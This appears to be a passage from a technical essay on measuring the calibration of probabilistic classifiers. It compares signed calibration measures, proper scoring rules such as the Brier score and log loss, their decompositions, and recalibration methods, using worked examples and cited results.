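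The function's estimates only need to fall on the correct side of the model's prediction. The correct side is easy to find when the model is badly miscalibrated, and a mistake has little effect when the model is nearly calibrated. The default function starts from temperature scaling and corrects it with up to 100 small decision trees, each fitted to the errors left by the earlier ones. It takes about 1.6 seconds per 1,000 predictions on a laptop.

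On the 176 two-class models from the previous section, the estimator recovered a median of 84% of the true calibration error. It ranked the models within each dataset less accurately than some simpler estimators that overestimate the error, with a rank correlation about 0.1 lower. An overestimate that is similar for all the models doesn't change their order.

The evidence for the two-part split itself is more limited. Berta, Braun and colleagues tested it on simulated forecasts that were over-confident, under-confident or a mixture of both, averaging ten runs of each. The estimator correctly put the whole error in one part in each of the first two cases and divided it evenly in the third. The totals were slightly below the true error. The larger benchmark measured only the full error, so it doesn't show how well the split works on realistic models.

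An earlier measure covers only one of the two parts. Thulasidasan, Chennupati and colleagues (2019), in *On Mixup Training*, defined the over-confidence error as

Σ (|B_m| / n) × conf(B_m) × max(conf(B_m) − acc(B_m), 0).

This measure ignores under-confident bins and multiplies the gap between confidence and accuracy in each over-confident bin by the bin's confidence. For the 100 predictions it gives 0.037, close to the 0.04 that the over-confident bins contribute without the weighting. In a two-class problem the weighting can't reduce the total by more than half, because confidence is never below 0.5. Like any penalty on over-confidence alone, the measure gives a perfect score to a model that is under-confident everywhere.

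### The entropic metric

The entropic metric of Sumler and colleagues is the difference between two log losses. The first is the log loss the model actually gets, and the second is the average log loss it would get if its own probabilities were true. For a two-class problem the difference is

(1/n) Σ (f_i − y_i) × ln(f_i / (1 − f_i)),

where f_i is the predicted probability of class 1 and y_i is the outcome. Positive values mean over-confidence.

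The formula is easier to interpret in terms of confidence. Let L = ln(c / (1 − c)) be the log-odds of a confidence c. A right answer scores −(1 − c)L and a wrong one scores cL, so at a confidence of 0.9 these are −0.22 and +1.98. If a group of answers all have confidence c and a fraction a of them are right, the average score is

(c − a) × L.

The metric is the signed gap multiplied by the log-odds of the confidence. At a given confidence, a gap of 0.05 gets a score of the same size whether the model is over-confident or under-confident. Over-confidence is penalized more because over-confident models tend to make predictions at higher confidences, where the log-odds are larger. An under-confident model with a gap of −0.15 at a confidence of 0.65 scores −0.09, while an over-confident model with a gap of +0.15 at 0.95 scores +0.44.

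A score of zero does not guarantee perfect calibration, although Lane writes that it means this. Positive and negative scores can cancel, and a forecast of 0.5 always scores 0 because L is 0 there.

Sumler and colleagues also tested the metric on three published classifiers, with ten bins of the class 1 probability for ECE.

| Classifier | ECE | Entropic metric |
|---|---|---|
| Hate speech in Portuguese sentences | 0.077 | 0.477 |
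| Cat or dog in a photograph | 0.023 | 0.060 |
| Sensitive content in online comments | 0.046 | 0.163 |

The entropic metric ranks the three classifiers in the same order as ECE but separates them more. When the hate speech classifier gave a probability above 0.9, hate speech was 30 percentage points less frequent than predicted. These errors have little effect on ECE because most predictions fell in bins with smaller gaps, but they have a large effect on the entropic metric because L is large near 1. In the simulations with noise, ECE was already 0.17 or higher, so the entropic metric added less.

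### The Calibrated Size Ratio

Martin-Maroto and colleagues measure each gap relative to the error rate that the confidence implies. Their Calibrated Size Ratio is

(1/N) Σ 1 / (1 − conf_i), summed over the wrong answers only,

where N is the number of all predictions. For answers with the same confidence c and accuracy a, it is (1 − a) / (1 − c), the actual error rate divided by the implied one. It is 1 for a calibrated model, above 1 for an over-confident one and below 1 for an under-confident one. A ratio of 10 means that a calibrated model would need ten times as many predictions to produce the same errors at the same confidences.

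In the example of 100 predictions, the ratios are 0.71 at a confidence of 0.65, 1.33 at 0.85 and 2 at 0.95. Their average, weighted by the number of predictions, is 1.54, mostly because half of the predictions are at 0.95. The signed gap for the same predictions is only +0.02.

Martin-Maroto and colleagues prove that ECE can be tiny while this ratio is arbitrarily large. In any set of N predictions with at least one wrong answer, we can set that answer aside and give every other prediction a confidence equal to the accuracy in its bin, so that these predictions have an ECE of 0. (Confidences of exactly 1 need a tiny reduction.) We then give the wrong answer a confidence of 1 − δ, where δ is very small. It adds less than 1/N to the ECE, because no single prediction can add more. But it adds 1/(Nδ) to the ratio, which grows without limit as δ shrinks.

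With 10,000 predictions and δ equal to one in a million, the ECE stays below 0.0001 while the ratio rises by 100. This example is extreme, but it also shows a weakness of the ratio, since a single mislabelled case could have the same effect. The ratio is infinite if a model gives a wrong answer a confidence of exactly 1.

To judge whether a ratio above 1 could be due to chance, Martin-Maroto and colleagues compare it with its standard deviation under perfect calibration,

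σ = √( (1/N²) Σ conf_i / (1 − conf_i) ),

summed over all predictions. They convert (ratio − 1) / σ into a "risk probability" with the normal distribution, so that a ratio one standard deviation above 1 gives 84%. This is 1 minus a one-sided p-value.

The normal distribution approximates the sum poorly when a few very confident predictions dominate it. If the other predictions in the example with 10,000 are all 90% confident, σ is about 0.10, so the extra 100 is nearly 1,000 standard deviations. But a calibrated model would get that one answer wrong one time in a million, which corresponds to fewer than five standard deviations under a normal distribution.

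In simulations, the measure distinguished over-confidence from under-confidence well. Martin-Maroto and colleagues combined ten distributions of confidence with eight relations between confidence and accuracy, and ran each combination 100 times. The average risk probability was between 87% and 100% for the three over-confident relations, between 9% and 42% for perfectly calibrated forecasts, and at most about 6% for the under-confident relations. With 100 predictions, 0.7% of calibrated samples were more than three standard deviations above 1, compared with 0.13% in theory.

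They also trained XGBoost models on 15 real datasets and recalibrated them with isotonic regression and Platt scaling. Isotonic regression, which fits a rising step curve to the outcomes, left 10 of the 15 models more than three standard deviations above 1, compared with 2 before recalibration. If all the held-out cases in its top step are positive, that step gets a value of exactly 1, and a later negative case there gets an extremely large penalty. Platt scaling, which fits a smooth S-shaped curve, left none that far above 1. Isotonic regression usually lowers ECE, so a developer who checked only ECE could miss the problem.

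A ratio of 1 doesn't guarantee calibration either. If half of a model's answers have a confidence of 0.8 and are right 90% of the time, and the other half have a confidence of 0.9 and are right 85% of the time, the ratios are 0.5 and 1.5. They average 1, but the ECE is 0.075.

The Estimated Calibration Index of Famiglini, Campagner and Cabitza (2023) also shows whether a model tends towards over-confidence or under-confidence. It uses normalised distances between confidence and accuracy, and Martin-Maroto and colleagues consider it essentially similar to ECE.

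### The calibration slope

Medical researchers can test a risk model on new patients with the calibration slope, an approach that goes back to the statistician David Cox in 1958. They fit a logistic regression to the new outcomes, with the log-odds of the predicted risk as its only feature:

log-odds of the event = a + b × (log-odds of the prediction).

A calibrated model has a slope b of 1 and an intercept a of 0. A slope below 1 means the predictions are too extreme, and a slope above 1 means they are not extreme enough.

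With an intercept of a = 0 and a slope of b = 0.5, patients with a predicted risk of 0.9 (odds of 9 to 1) have actual odds of 3 to 1, a risk of 0.75, and patients with a predicted risk of 0.1 have an actual risk of 0.25. With a = 0 and b = 2, a predicted risk of 0.6 corresponds to an actual risk of 0.69. In a two-class problem with a = 0, the best temperature for temperature scaling is 1/b.

The slope distinguishes two effects of added features described in the third section. The logistic regression with many features and few training cases had weights that were 10% too large overall and pointed 20 degrees away from the correct direction, which corresponds to a slope of about 0.83. The heavily penalised model that predicted 0.6 when it should have predicted 0.9 has a slope of 5.4.

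Predictions that are too close to the event rate are not always under-confident, as the fifth section explained. The slope can also miss errors that don't follow a straight line in log-odds, such as predictions that are too extreme in one range and too moderate in another. Lane reports that on simulated data, Cox's method missed miscalibration more often than T-Cal did, a test based on a debiased squared error.

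### The three-signal example

In two variants of the three-signal example, a model gained two signals and became more accurate, but its ECE rose. One variant averaged three calibrated forecasts, and the other multiplied the odds correctly but counted the first signal twice. The table adds the model that counted a single signal three times. All values are exact, with no sampling error.

| Measure | Average of three forecasts | Three signals, first counted twice | One signal counted three times | Calibrated model |
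|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0.192 | 0.051 | 0.185 | 0 |
| Signed gap | −0.192 | +0.051 | +0.185 | 0 |
| Over-confident part | 0 | 0.051 | 0.185 | 0 |
| Under-confident part | 0.192 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Signed error for class 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Over-confidence error | 0 | 0.048 | 0.182 | 0 |
| Entropic metric | −0.172 | +0.158 | +0.768 | 0 |
| Calibrated Size Ratio | 0.28 | 3.3 | 13 | 1 |
| Calibration slope | 3.2 | 0.62 | 0.33 | 1 |

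The signed gap and the two-part split give the same information here, because each model errs in only one direction. The class 1 version is 0 for every model because the event happens in half of the cases and each model's predictions are symmetric between "yes" and "no".

The average has the worst ECE of the three models, but the model that counts one signal three times is by far the most over-confident by both the entropic metric and the Calibrated Size Ratio. It makes 13 times as many errors as its confidence implies.

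The slope also shows how to correct the average. Multiplying its log-odds by 3.2 raises its two confidence levels from 0.80 and 0.60 to about 0.99 and 0.79, close to the true accuracies of 0.985 and 0.80. The ECE falls from 0.192 to about 0.009, and the accuracy stays the same.

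## Proper scoring rules and what they add

The measures in the previous section show whether a model is over-confident or under-confident, but not which of two models makes better forecasts. In the three-signal example, the average of three forecasts is more accurate than the one-signal forecast, even though the average has a large calibration error and the one-signal forecast has none. Proper scoring rules can compare the two because they reflect both calibration and the information in the forecasts.

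### The Brier score and log loss

If f is the probability a model gives to class 1 and y is the outcome, 1 or 0, the Brier score is the average of (f − y)². The log loss is the average of −ln f when y is 1 and −ln(1 − f) when y is 0.

A strictly proper rule, as the first section explained, gives the best expected score only to a forecaster who states the true probability. Under a rule that is merely proper, other statements may tie with the true one. Suppose an event has a true probability q and a forecaster states p. The expected Brier score is

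q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²

= (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

If an event has probability q, the expected Brier score of a forecast p is (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The second term does not depend on the forecast, so the expected score is lowest when p = q. If the chance of rain is 0.3, a forecast of 0.3 has an expected score of 0.21, compared with 0.25 for a forecast of 0.5 and 0.30 for a forecast of 0. The expected log loss is also lowest at p = q, because its slope, (p − q) / (p(1 − p)), is negative when p is below q and positive when p is above it.

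Without the squaring, the score would not be proper. If an event has probability q and the forecast is p, the expected absolute difference between forecast and outcome is q + p(1 − 2q), which is linear in p. When the chance of rain is 0.3, this is lowest at p = 0, so a forecaster scored this way would do best to say that rain is impossible.

### Why calibration error is not a proper score

The rain forecasters from the first section all have an ECE of 0, but their Brier scores improve from 0.21 with the base rate alone to 0.15 with pressure and 0.11 with both pressure and wind.

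A forecaster can lower its ECE by discarding information. In the three-signal example, the average of three forecasts has an ECE of 0.192 and a Brier score of 0.122. If the forecaster stated 0.5 in every case instead, the ECE would fall to 0 but the Brier score would worsen to 0.25.

Manokhin and Grønhaug (2026), in *Classifier Calibration at Scale*, tested 21 classifiers on two-class problems with tabular data. One always predicted the class frequencies, whatever the features. It had the best average rank on the Estimated Calibration Index, 3.16, but only three others tended to do worse on log loss.

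Less extreme cases are harder to spot. *RCProb* (2026) compares methods that reduce a large collection of decision trees to readable rules. DFT had the lowest ECE, with a mean predicted probability of 0.723 and an accuracy of 71.7%. The paper's own method was more over-confident, with a mean predicted probability of 0.910 and an accuracy of 86.1%, but its Brier score and log loss were much better.

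The absolute gap in ECE also cannot be the calibration part of any proper score. Ferrer and Ramos (2024), in *Evaluating Posterior Probabilities*, explain that under any such calibration part, the best single probability for several groups of cases is the average of their true frequencies. Suppose three groups of equal size have true frequencies of 10%, 10% and 70%. The mean squared distance to these frequencies is smallest at their average, 0.3, but the mean absolute distance is smallest at their median, 0.1. *V-ECE* shows that the absolute gap does fit into the same framework if the scoring rule can change with the forecast.

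### Splitting the Brier score

The two-line calculation above also separates calibration from information. Take all the cases with the same forecast f, and let C be the fraction of them in which the event happens. Putting f in place of p and C in place of q, the average Brier score of these cases is (f − C)² + C(1 − C). Averaging over all the forecasts gives

Brier score = E[(f − C)²] + E[C(1 − C)].

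The term E[(f − C)²] is the calibration error, with squared gaps instead of absolute ones. The term E[C(1 − C)] is the refinement error, the Brier score that would remain if every forecast were replaced by the true frequency of the event given that forecast. It is 0 if, for each forecast value, the event either always happens or never happens, and it equals the variance of the outcome if the forecasts carry no information.

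Sanders published this split in 1963, and Bröcker extended it to all proper scoring rules in 2009. For the log loss, the calibration error in each group is C ln(C/f) + (1 − C) ln((1 − C)/(1 − f)), and the refinement error is the entropy −C ln C − (1 − C) ln(1 − C).

In the three-signal example, the average of three forecasts has a calibration error of 0.52 × 0.185² + 0.48 × 0.20² = 0.037 and a refinement error of 0.52 × 0.985 × 0.015 + 0.48 × 0.80 × 0.20 = 0.085. The table compares this average with the other models. The parts may not add up exactly because of rounding.

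| Model | ECE | Calibration error | Refinement error | Brier score | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate only | 0 | 0 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.693 |
| One signal | 0 | 0 | 0.160 | 0.160 | 0.500 |
| Average of three forecasts | 0.192 | 0.037 | 0.085 | 0.122 | 0.411 |
| Three signals, first counted twice | 0.051 | 0.006 | 0.099 | 0.106 | 0.354 |
| One signal counted three times | 0.185 | 0.034 | 0.160 | 0.194 | 0.847 |
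| Correct combination | 0 | 0 | 0.085 | 0.085 | 0.282 |

When the forecaster with one signal starts to average three, the refinement error falls by 0.075 and the calibration error rises by 0.037, so the forecasts are better overall. The model that counts one signal three times gets nearly the same increase in calibration error but no improvement in refinement, a difference that ECE alone can't show.

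The average has the same refinement error as the correct combination, 0.085, because averaging loses no information here. The model that counts the first signal twice has a better Brier score than the average. Its refinement error is worse, however, because it discards evidence when the other two signals contradict the first.

*Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (Charpentier and Fernandes Machado, 2026) further divides the refinement error into the loss from information that the features contain but the forecast does not, and the uncertainty that remains even with perfect use of the features. In the example that began the third section, an event happens in 90% of cases after a high reading and 10% after a low one. A model that ignores the reading and always says 0.5 has no calibration error, but it loses 0.16 by leaving out the feature. A model that says 0.6 after a high reading and 0.4 after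 a low one loses nothing from missing information, because its forecasts separate the two readings completely, but it has a calibration error of 0.09. The remaining uncertainty is 0.09 for both models. Making partial use of the feature therefore replaces the loss from missing information with a smaller calibration error.

### How recalibration works

Recalibration replaces each forecast f with g(f), where g is a function fitted on held-out cases with known outcomes. Held-out cases are necessary because a model's probabilities are usually better calibrated on its training data than on new data.

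In a two-class problem, temperature scaling divides the log-odds of every forecast by a temperature T, usually chosen to minimize log loss on the held-out cases. The model that counts one signal three times needs T = 3, which turns its odds of 64 to 1 into 4 to 1 and its confidence of 0.985 into 0.80.

Platt scaling is a logistic regression with the model's score as its only feature, so it multiplies the score by one number and adds another. The added number lets it correct probabilities that are too high or too low overall. Temperature scaling always leaves a forecast of 0.5 unchanged, so it can't correct that forecast for an event that happens 30% of the time. It also couldn't have fixed the scores of the base version of Llama 3 8B in the census experiment, which were nearly all above 0.5.

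Isotonic regression can fit any curve that never decreases. It sorts the held-out cases by score and starts with each outcome as its own step. Whenever a step is higher than the next one, it merges the two and sets the merged step to the average of their outcomes. If the outcomes in order of score are 0, 1, 0, 1, 1, the second is higher than the third, so both become 0.5 and the result is 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1, 1. Ferrer and Ramos note that, on the data used to fit it, this curve is the best non-decreasing one under every proper scoring rule. Isotonic regression also overfits easily, as the predictions of exactly 0 and 1 from only five cases suggest.

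### Calibration measured by what recalibration gains

The best possible g replaces each forecast f with its true frequency C, which leaves only the refinement error. Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Early Stopping*, prove this for any proper scoring rule and any number of classes:

refinement error = the lowest score that any g can achieve,

calibration error = the model's score − that lowest score.

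Searching over every possible g is impossible with a finite data set, so in practice the search covers one family, such as temperature scaling. Ferrer and Ramos call the resulting improvement in the score the calibration loss, and recommend dividing it by the original score. In the three-signal example, temperature scaling lowers the log loss of the average from 0.411 to 0.282, a relative calibration loss of 31%. It lowers the log loss of the model that counts one signal three times from 0.847 to 0.500, or 41%.

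After recalibration, the average has nearly the same score as the correct combination, while the other model only recovers the score of a single signal. Its forecasts contain the information in one signal, and no function of them can contain more.

Ferrer and Ramos measured the calibration loss of published systems for speech, images and text. They recalibrated by multiplying the log-probabilities by a single number and adding a constant for each class. They fitted these values by cross-validation, so no case was recalibrated with values fitted to it. The log losses in the table are divided by the log loss of always predicting the class frequencies, so a value above 1 is worse than using no features.

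| System | ECE before | Log loss before | Log loss after | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 with four examples, film reviews | 34.4% | 1.073 | 0.404 | 62.4% |
| Voice comparison (FVCAUS) | 1.8% | 1.966 | 0.008 | 99.6% |
| RepVGG, photographs in 100 categories | 5.6% | 0.200 | 0.198 | 0.8% |
| RepVGG, photographs in 10 categories | 3.2% | 0.092 | 0.074 | 19.9% |
| ResNet-20, photographs in 10 categories | 3.9% | 0.122 | 0.101 | 17.2% |

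The voice system had an ECE of only 1.8%, but nearly all of its log loss came from miscalibration. Before recalibration, its log loss was almost twice that of always predicting the base rate, and afterwards its forecasts were almost perfect. The first RepVGG network had a higher ECE, but recalibration barely helped it. Perhaps the error in the favoured class's probability did little harm to the forecast as a whole, or perhaps this kind of recalibration could not correct it.

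On the ten-category photographs, the RepVGG network scored better before recalibration (0.092) than the ResNet-20 did after it (0.101), although the RepVGG's ECE was four times as high. Ferrer and Ramos conclude that calibration measures should never be used to decide which of two systems is better, only to show a developer whether a system needs recalibration.

### Under-confidence is cheap to remove

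Berta and colleagues analyse a simple case in which one number is enough to remove all the miscalibration. The features in each class follow a bell-shaped distribution with a different centre, the two classes are equally common, and the model has the same form as logistic regression. As in the third section, accuracy depends on the direction of the weights and confidence on their length. They call these the model's expertise level and confidence level. The error rate and the refinement error depend only on the expertise level, and the model is calibrated when the two levels are equal.

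If the confidence level is half the expertise level, all the model's log-odds are half as large as they should be. For example, it predicts 0.73 when it should predict 0.88. Temperature scaling with T = 0.5 corrects every forecast and leaves the refinement error unchanged. A model becomes under-confident in this way when new features raise its expertise level more than its confidence level.

For the same reason, Berta and colleagues advise developers not to worry about calibration error during training. A neural network's calibration error and refinement error often reach their lowest points at different times, so the usual practice, stopping when the log loss is lowest, is a compromise between the two. Berta and colleagues instead stop training when the log loss *after temperature scaling* is lowest, and then recalibrate. On image classifiers, this gave a lower final log loss than the usual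 practice. It also helped on most of the 65 tabular data sets with at least 10,000 cases, but the results on smaller sets were noisier.

Recalibration that fits only one or two numbers needs little data. In a simulation by Ferrer and Ramos with 400 cases, their recalibration correctly detected which models were miscalibrated, even when they fitted it on the same cases they scored. Histogram binning, which replaces each forecast with the event's frequency in its bin, made calibrated forecasts worse when fitted by cross-validation, so the calibration loss came out negative. When fitted on the test cases, it falsely indicated miscalibration.

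Recalibrating a model that is already good can make its predictions worse. Manokhin and Grønhaug applied five recalibration methods to their classifiers. Platt scaling reduced the log loss by 9.75% on average but helped in only 49.8% of cases, and isotonic regression slightly increased the log loss. Venn–Abers prediction, which is based on isotonic regression, gave the largest average reduction, 14.2%. Some of the strongest models, including CatBoost, which builds sequences of decision trees, usually did better without any recalibration. Part of the harm comes from holding out cases for recalibration that could have been used for training.

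Charpentier and Fernandes Machado found similar harm on a set of German credit records. A flexible rising curve lowered the log loss of a logistic regression from 0.73 to 0.55, but raised that of a random forest from 0.52 to 0.63 and that of the two models' average from 0.52 to 0.75.

### What recalibration cannot recover

In a simulation with two correlated features, Charpentier and Fernandes Machado compared a logistic regression on one feature with one on both. Recalibration removed almost all of the calibration error from each model but left the loss of information essentially unchanged. Adding the second feature reduced that loss substantially. If a model lacks information, the remedy is a better feature or a better model, and either usually takes more work than fitting a temperature.

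Recalibration also can't separate cases that have the same forecast. Heiss, Lambrecht and colleagues (2026) point out in *JUCAL* that an ensemble of neural networks can be under-confident on familiar inputs and over-confident on unfamiliar ones. If both kinds of input get a confidence of 0.8, any single temperature that improves calibration on one kind worsens it on the other.

Their method adjusts the separate forecasts before averaging them. It uses one number to scale each network's confidence and another to scale how much the networks disagree, and it fits both by minimizing log loss on held-out cases. Since networks disagree more on unfamiliar inputs, the method can lower confidence there while raising it elsewhere. On text classification tasks it reduced log loss by up to 15% compared with earlier methods. This works because the plain average may lose the information in the disagreement.

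Estienne and colleagues found that temperature scaling was often ineffective for language models used as classifiers, and that adding a constant for each class helped significantly. This correction sometimes worked about as well as fine-tuning the model on examples of the task. Fine-tuning greatly improved the models' decisions, but it overfitted and left their probabilities in need of recalibration.

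### Methods that lower ECE and damage the forecast

*Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (Chidambaram and Ge, 2024) uses a deliberately useless recalibration method, mean replacement, to show how easily ECE can mislead. The method measures a classifier's accuracy on held-out data and assigns that number as the confidence of every prediction. The predicted classes stay the same, so accuracy does not change, and ECE is close to 0. But the confidence no longer shows which answers are likely to be wrong.

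They tried it on a Vision Transformer that sorts photographs into ImageNet's 1,000 categories, using 10,000 images for recalibration and 40,000 for testing. The Brier score here sums the squared differences over all the classes, so in a two-class problem it would be twice the figure used elsewhere.

| Recalibration | Accuracy | ECE | Log loss | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.1% | 0.094 | 0.65 | 0.227 |
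| Temperature scaling | 85.1% | 0.026 | 0.57 | 0.220 |
| Isotonic regression | 83.8% | 0.045 | infinite | 0.241 |
| Histogram binning | 82.0% | 0.051 | infinite | 0.272 |
| Mean replacement | 85.1% | 0.002 | 1.45 | 0.275 |

Mean replacement has the best accuracy and ECE in the table, but its log loss is more than twice that of the unadjusted predictions. Isotonic regression and histogram binning, both standard methods, also lowered the ECE but made the Brier score worse. Their log loss is infinite because they gave a probability of 0 to some classes that turned out to be correct.

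Temperature scaling improved every measure except accuracy, which it can't change. It raised the model's confidences, so the original model was under-confident. Adjusting the temperature, a single parameter, removed most of the original ECE of 0.094.

Histogram binning loses information whenever it gives the same number to forecasts that should get different ones. Sun and colleagues show that the best number of equally filled bins grows with the cube root of the number of cases, as in the rule for measuring calibration in the sixth section. Mean replacement is the extreme case of histogram binning, with a single bin. In the three-signal example, it would give the average of three forecasts a confidence of 0.896 in every case. The ECE would be 0 and the Brier score 0.093, which is better than the original 0.122 but worse than the 0.085 from temperature scaling.

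Many influential papers emphasised or reported only accuracy and measures like ECE. Chidambaram and Ge list the image studies by Minderer and colleagues and by Wen and colleagues among them, without disputing the findings. Adding Mixup to an ensemble, for example, raised both accuracy and ECE, and without a proper score readers can't tell whether the probabilities became better or worse overall.

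Estienne and colleagues discuss a study by Tian and colleagues (2023) of how language models express confidence. On a set of trivia questions, the original probabilities had the best Brier score, which is a proper score, but the proposed calibration methods had the best ECE. Estienne and colleagues would choose the original probabilities, because the calibration methods had made it harder to tell right answers from wrong ones.

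Chidambaram and Ge advise researchers to choose a proper score and report it with its matching calibration error. For the Brier score, that error is the squared gap between confidence and accuracy. They prove that the square is the only whole-number power of this gap that matches a proper score in this way. The matching error shows how much of the score comes from miscalibration, which ECE reported with log loss does not.

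They also warn against a shortcut for problems with many classes, which is to score only the confidence in the favoured class against whether that class was right. If a model with 1,000 classes always favours a wrong one, with a confidence barely above 0.001, its confidence Brier score is about 0.000001, because it gives the wrong class almost no probability. Its Brier score over all the classes is about 1, which is very bad.

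### Limits of a single score

A total score does not show the direction of a model's error. The cautious and sure models from the fifth section both have a Brier score of 0.15² + 0.16, about 0.18. A calibrated model that is always 76% confident has about the same score, because 0.76 × 0.24 is also about 0.18. The cautious model needs more confidence, the sure model needs less, and the calibrated model needs better features. Splitting the score into calibration and refinement distinguishes the calibrated model from the other two, but only the signed gap distinguishes the cautious model from the sure one.

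A proper score combines calibration with accuracy, which makes it useful for choosing a model but poor for diagnosing what is wrong with one. When a model gains features, its log loss can improve even as its calibration error grows, as happens with the average of three forecasts. A developer who looked only at the improvement would miss a further gain from temperature scaling. Accuracy-controlled comparison instead removes the differences in accuracy to look at confidence alone.

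Scores are also hard to compare between tasks. When an event happens half the time, always predicting the base rate gives a Brier score of 0.25, so a score of 0.01 is excellent. When the event happens 1% of the time, always predicting the base rate scores 0.0099, so a model with a score of 0.01 is slightly worse than that baseline. Ferrer and Ramos recommend dividing a model's score by the baseline's, as in their table above.

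In the census results, predicting the base rate of 37% for everyone gives a Brier score of 0.233. Divided by that score, the Brier score is 0.86 for the base version of Llama 3 70B and 1.16 for the instruction-tuned version. Predicting 37% for everyone would therefore have scored better than the tuned model, even though that model ranked people well. Dividing by the base rate's score doesn't make tasks fully comparable, because some outcomes are harder to predict than others even with the best features.

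The result can also depend on the scoring rule. In the three-signal example, the model that counts one signal three times has a better Brier score than the base rate (0.194 against 0.250) but a worse log loss (0.847 against 0.693). The difference comes from the 20% of cases where the model is 98.5% confident and wrong.

| Confidence in a wrong answer | Brier penalty | Log loss penalty |
|---|---|---|
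| 0.9 | 0.81 | 2.3 |
| 0.99 | 0.98 | 4.6 |
| 0.9999 | 1.00 | 9.2 |
| 1 | 1 | infinite |

The Brier penalty can't exceed 1, so a model gets only a slightly larger penalty for being certain and wrong than for being 99% sure and wrong. A single certain mistake makes the log loss infinite, however good the other forecasts are, and a mislabelled test case can do the same.

The two rules also weight decision thresholds differently. Proper scores average decision costs over all thresholds, as the fifth section described, and *Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold Queries* (2026) explains that each rule weights those thresholds in its own way. The Brier score gives all thresholds the same weight. The log loss weights a threshold t by 1 / (t(1 − t)), so a threshold of 0.99 counts about 25 times as much as one of 0.5. Ferrer and Ramos prefer the log loss for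 high-stakes uses, where extreme probabilities matter most. If an application's costs are known, they recommend scoring the decisions at those costs instead.

In the example of the cautious and sure models, the log loss also penalises over-confidence more than equally large under-confidence. The cautious model's log loss is 0.555 and the sure model's is 0.640, while the Brier score penalises both equally. Proper scores for numerical forecasts, such as next week's deaths from a disease, also penalise over-confidence and under-confidence unequally. Buchweitz, Romano and Tibshirani (2025), in *Asymmetric Penalties Underlie Proper Loss Functions in Probabilistic Forecasting*, compared two wrong forecasts of a normally distributed quantity, one with double the true variance and one with half. The wider forecast scores better under the log loss, but the narrower, over-confident one scores better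 under the continuous ranked probability score, another common proper rule.

The same preference showed up in rankings of real Covid-19 forecasters. The team ranked second by log loss was fourth by the other score, and the team ranked sixth by log loss was second. *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) cites a finding by Merkle and Steyvers (2013) that changing the score can also reorder classifiers. A perfect forecast is best under every proper rule, but different proper rules can rank two imperfect forecasts differently.
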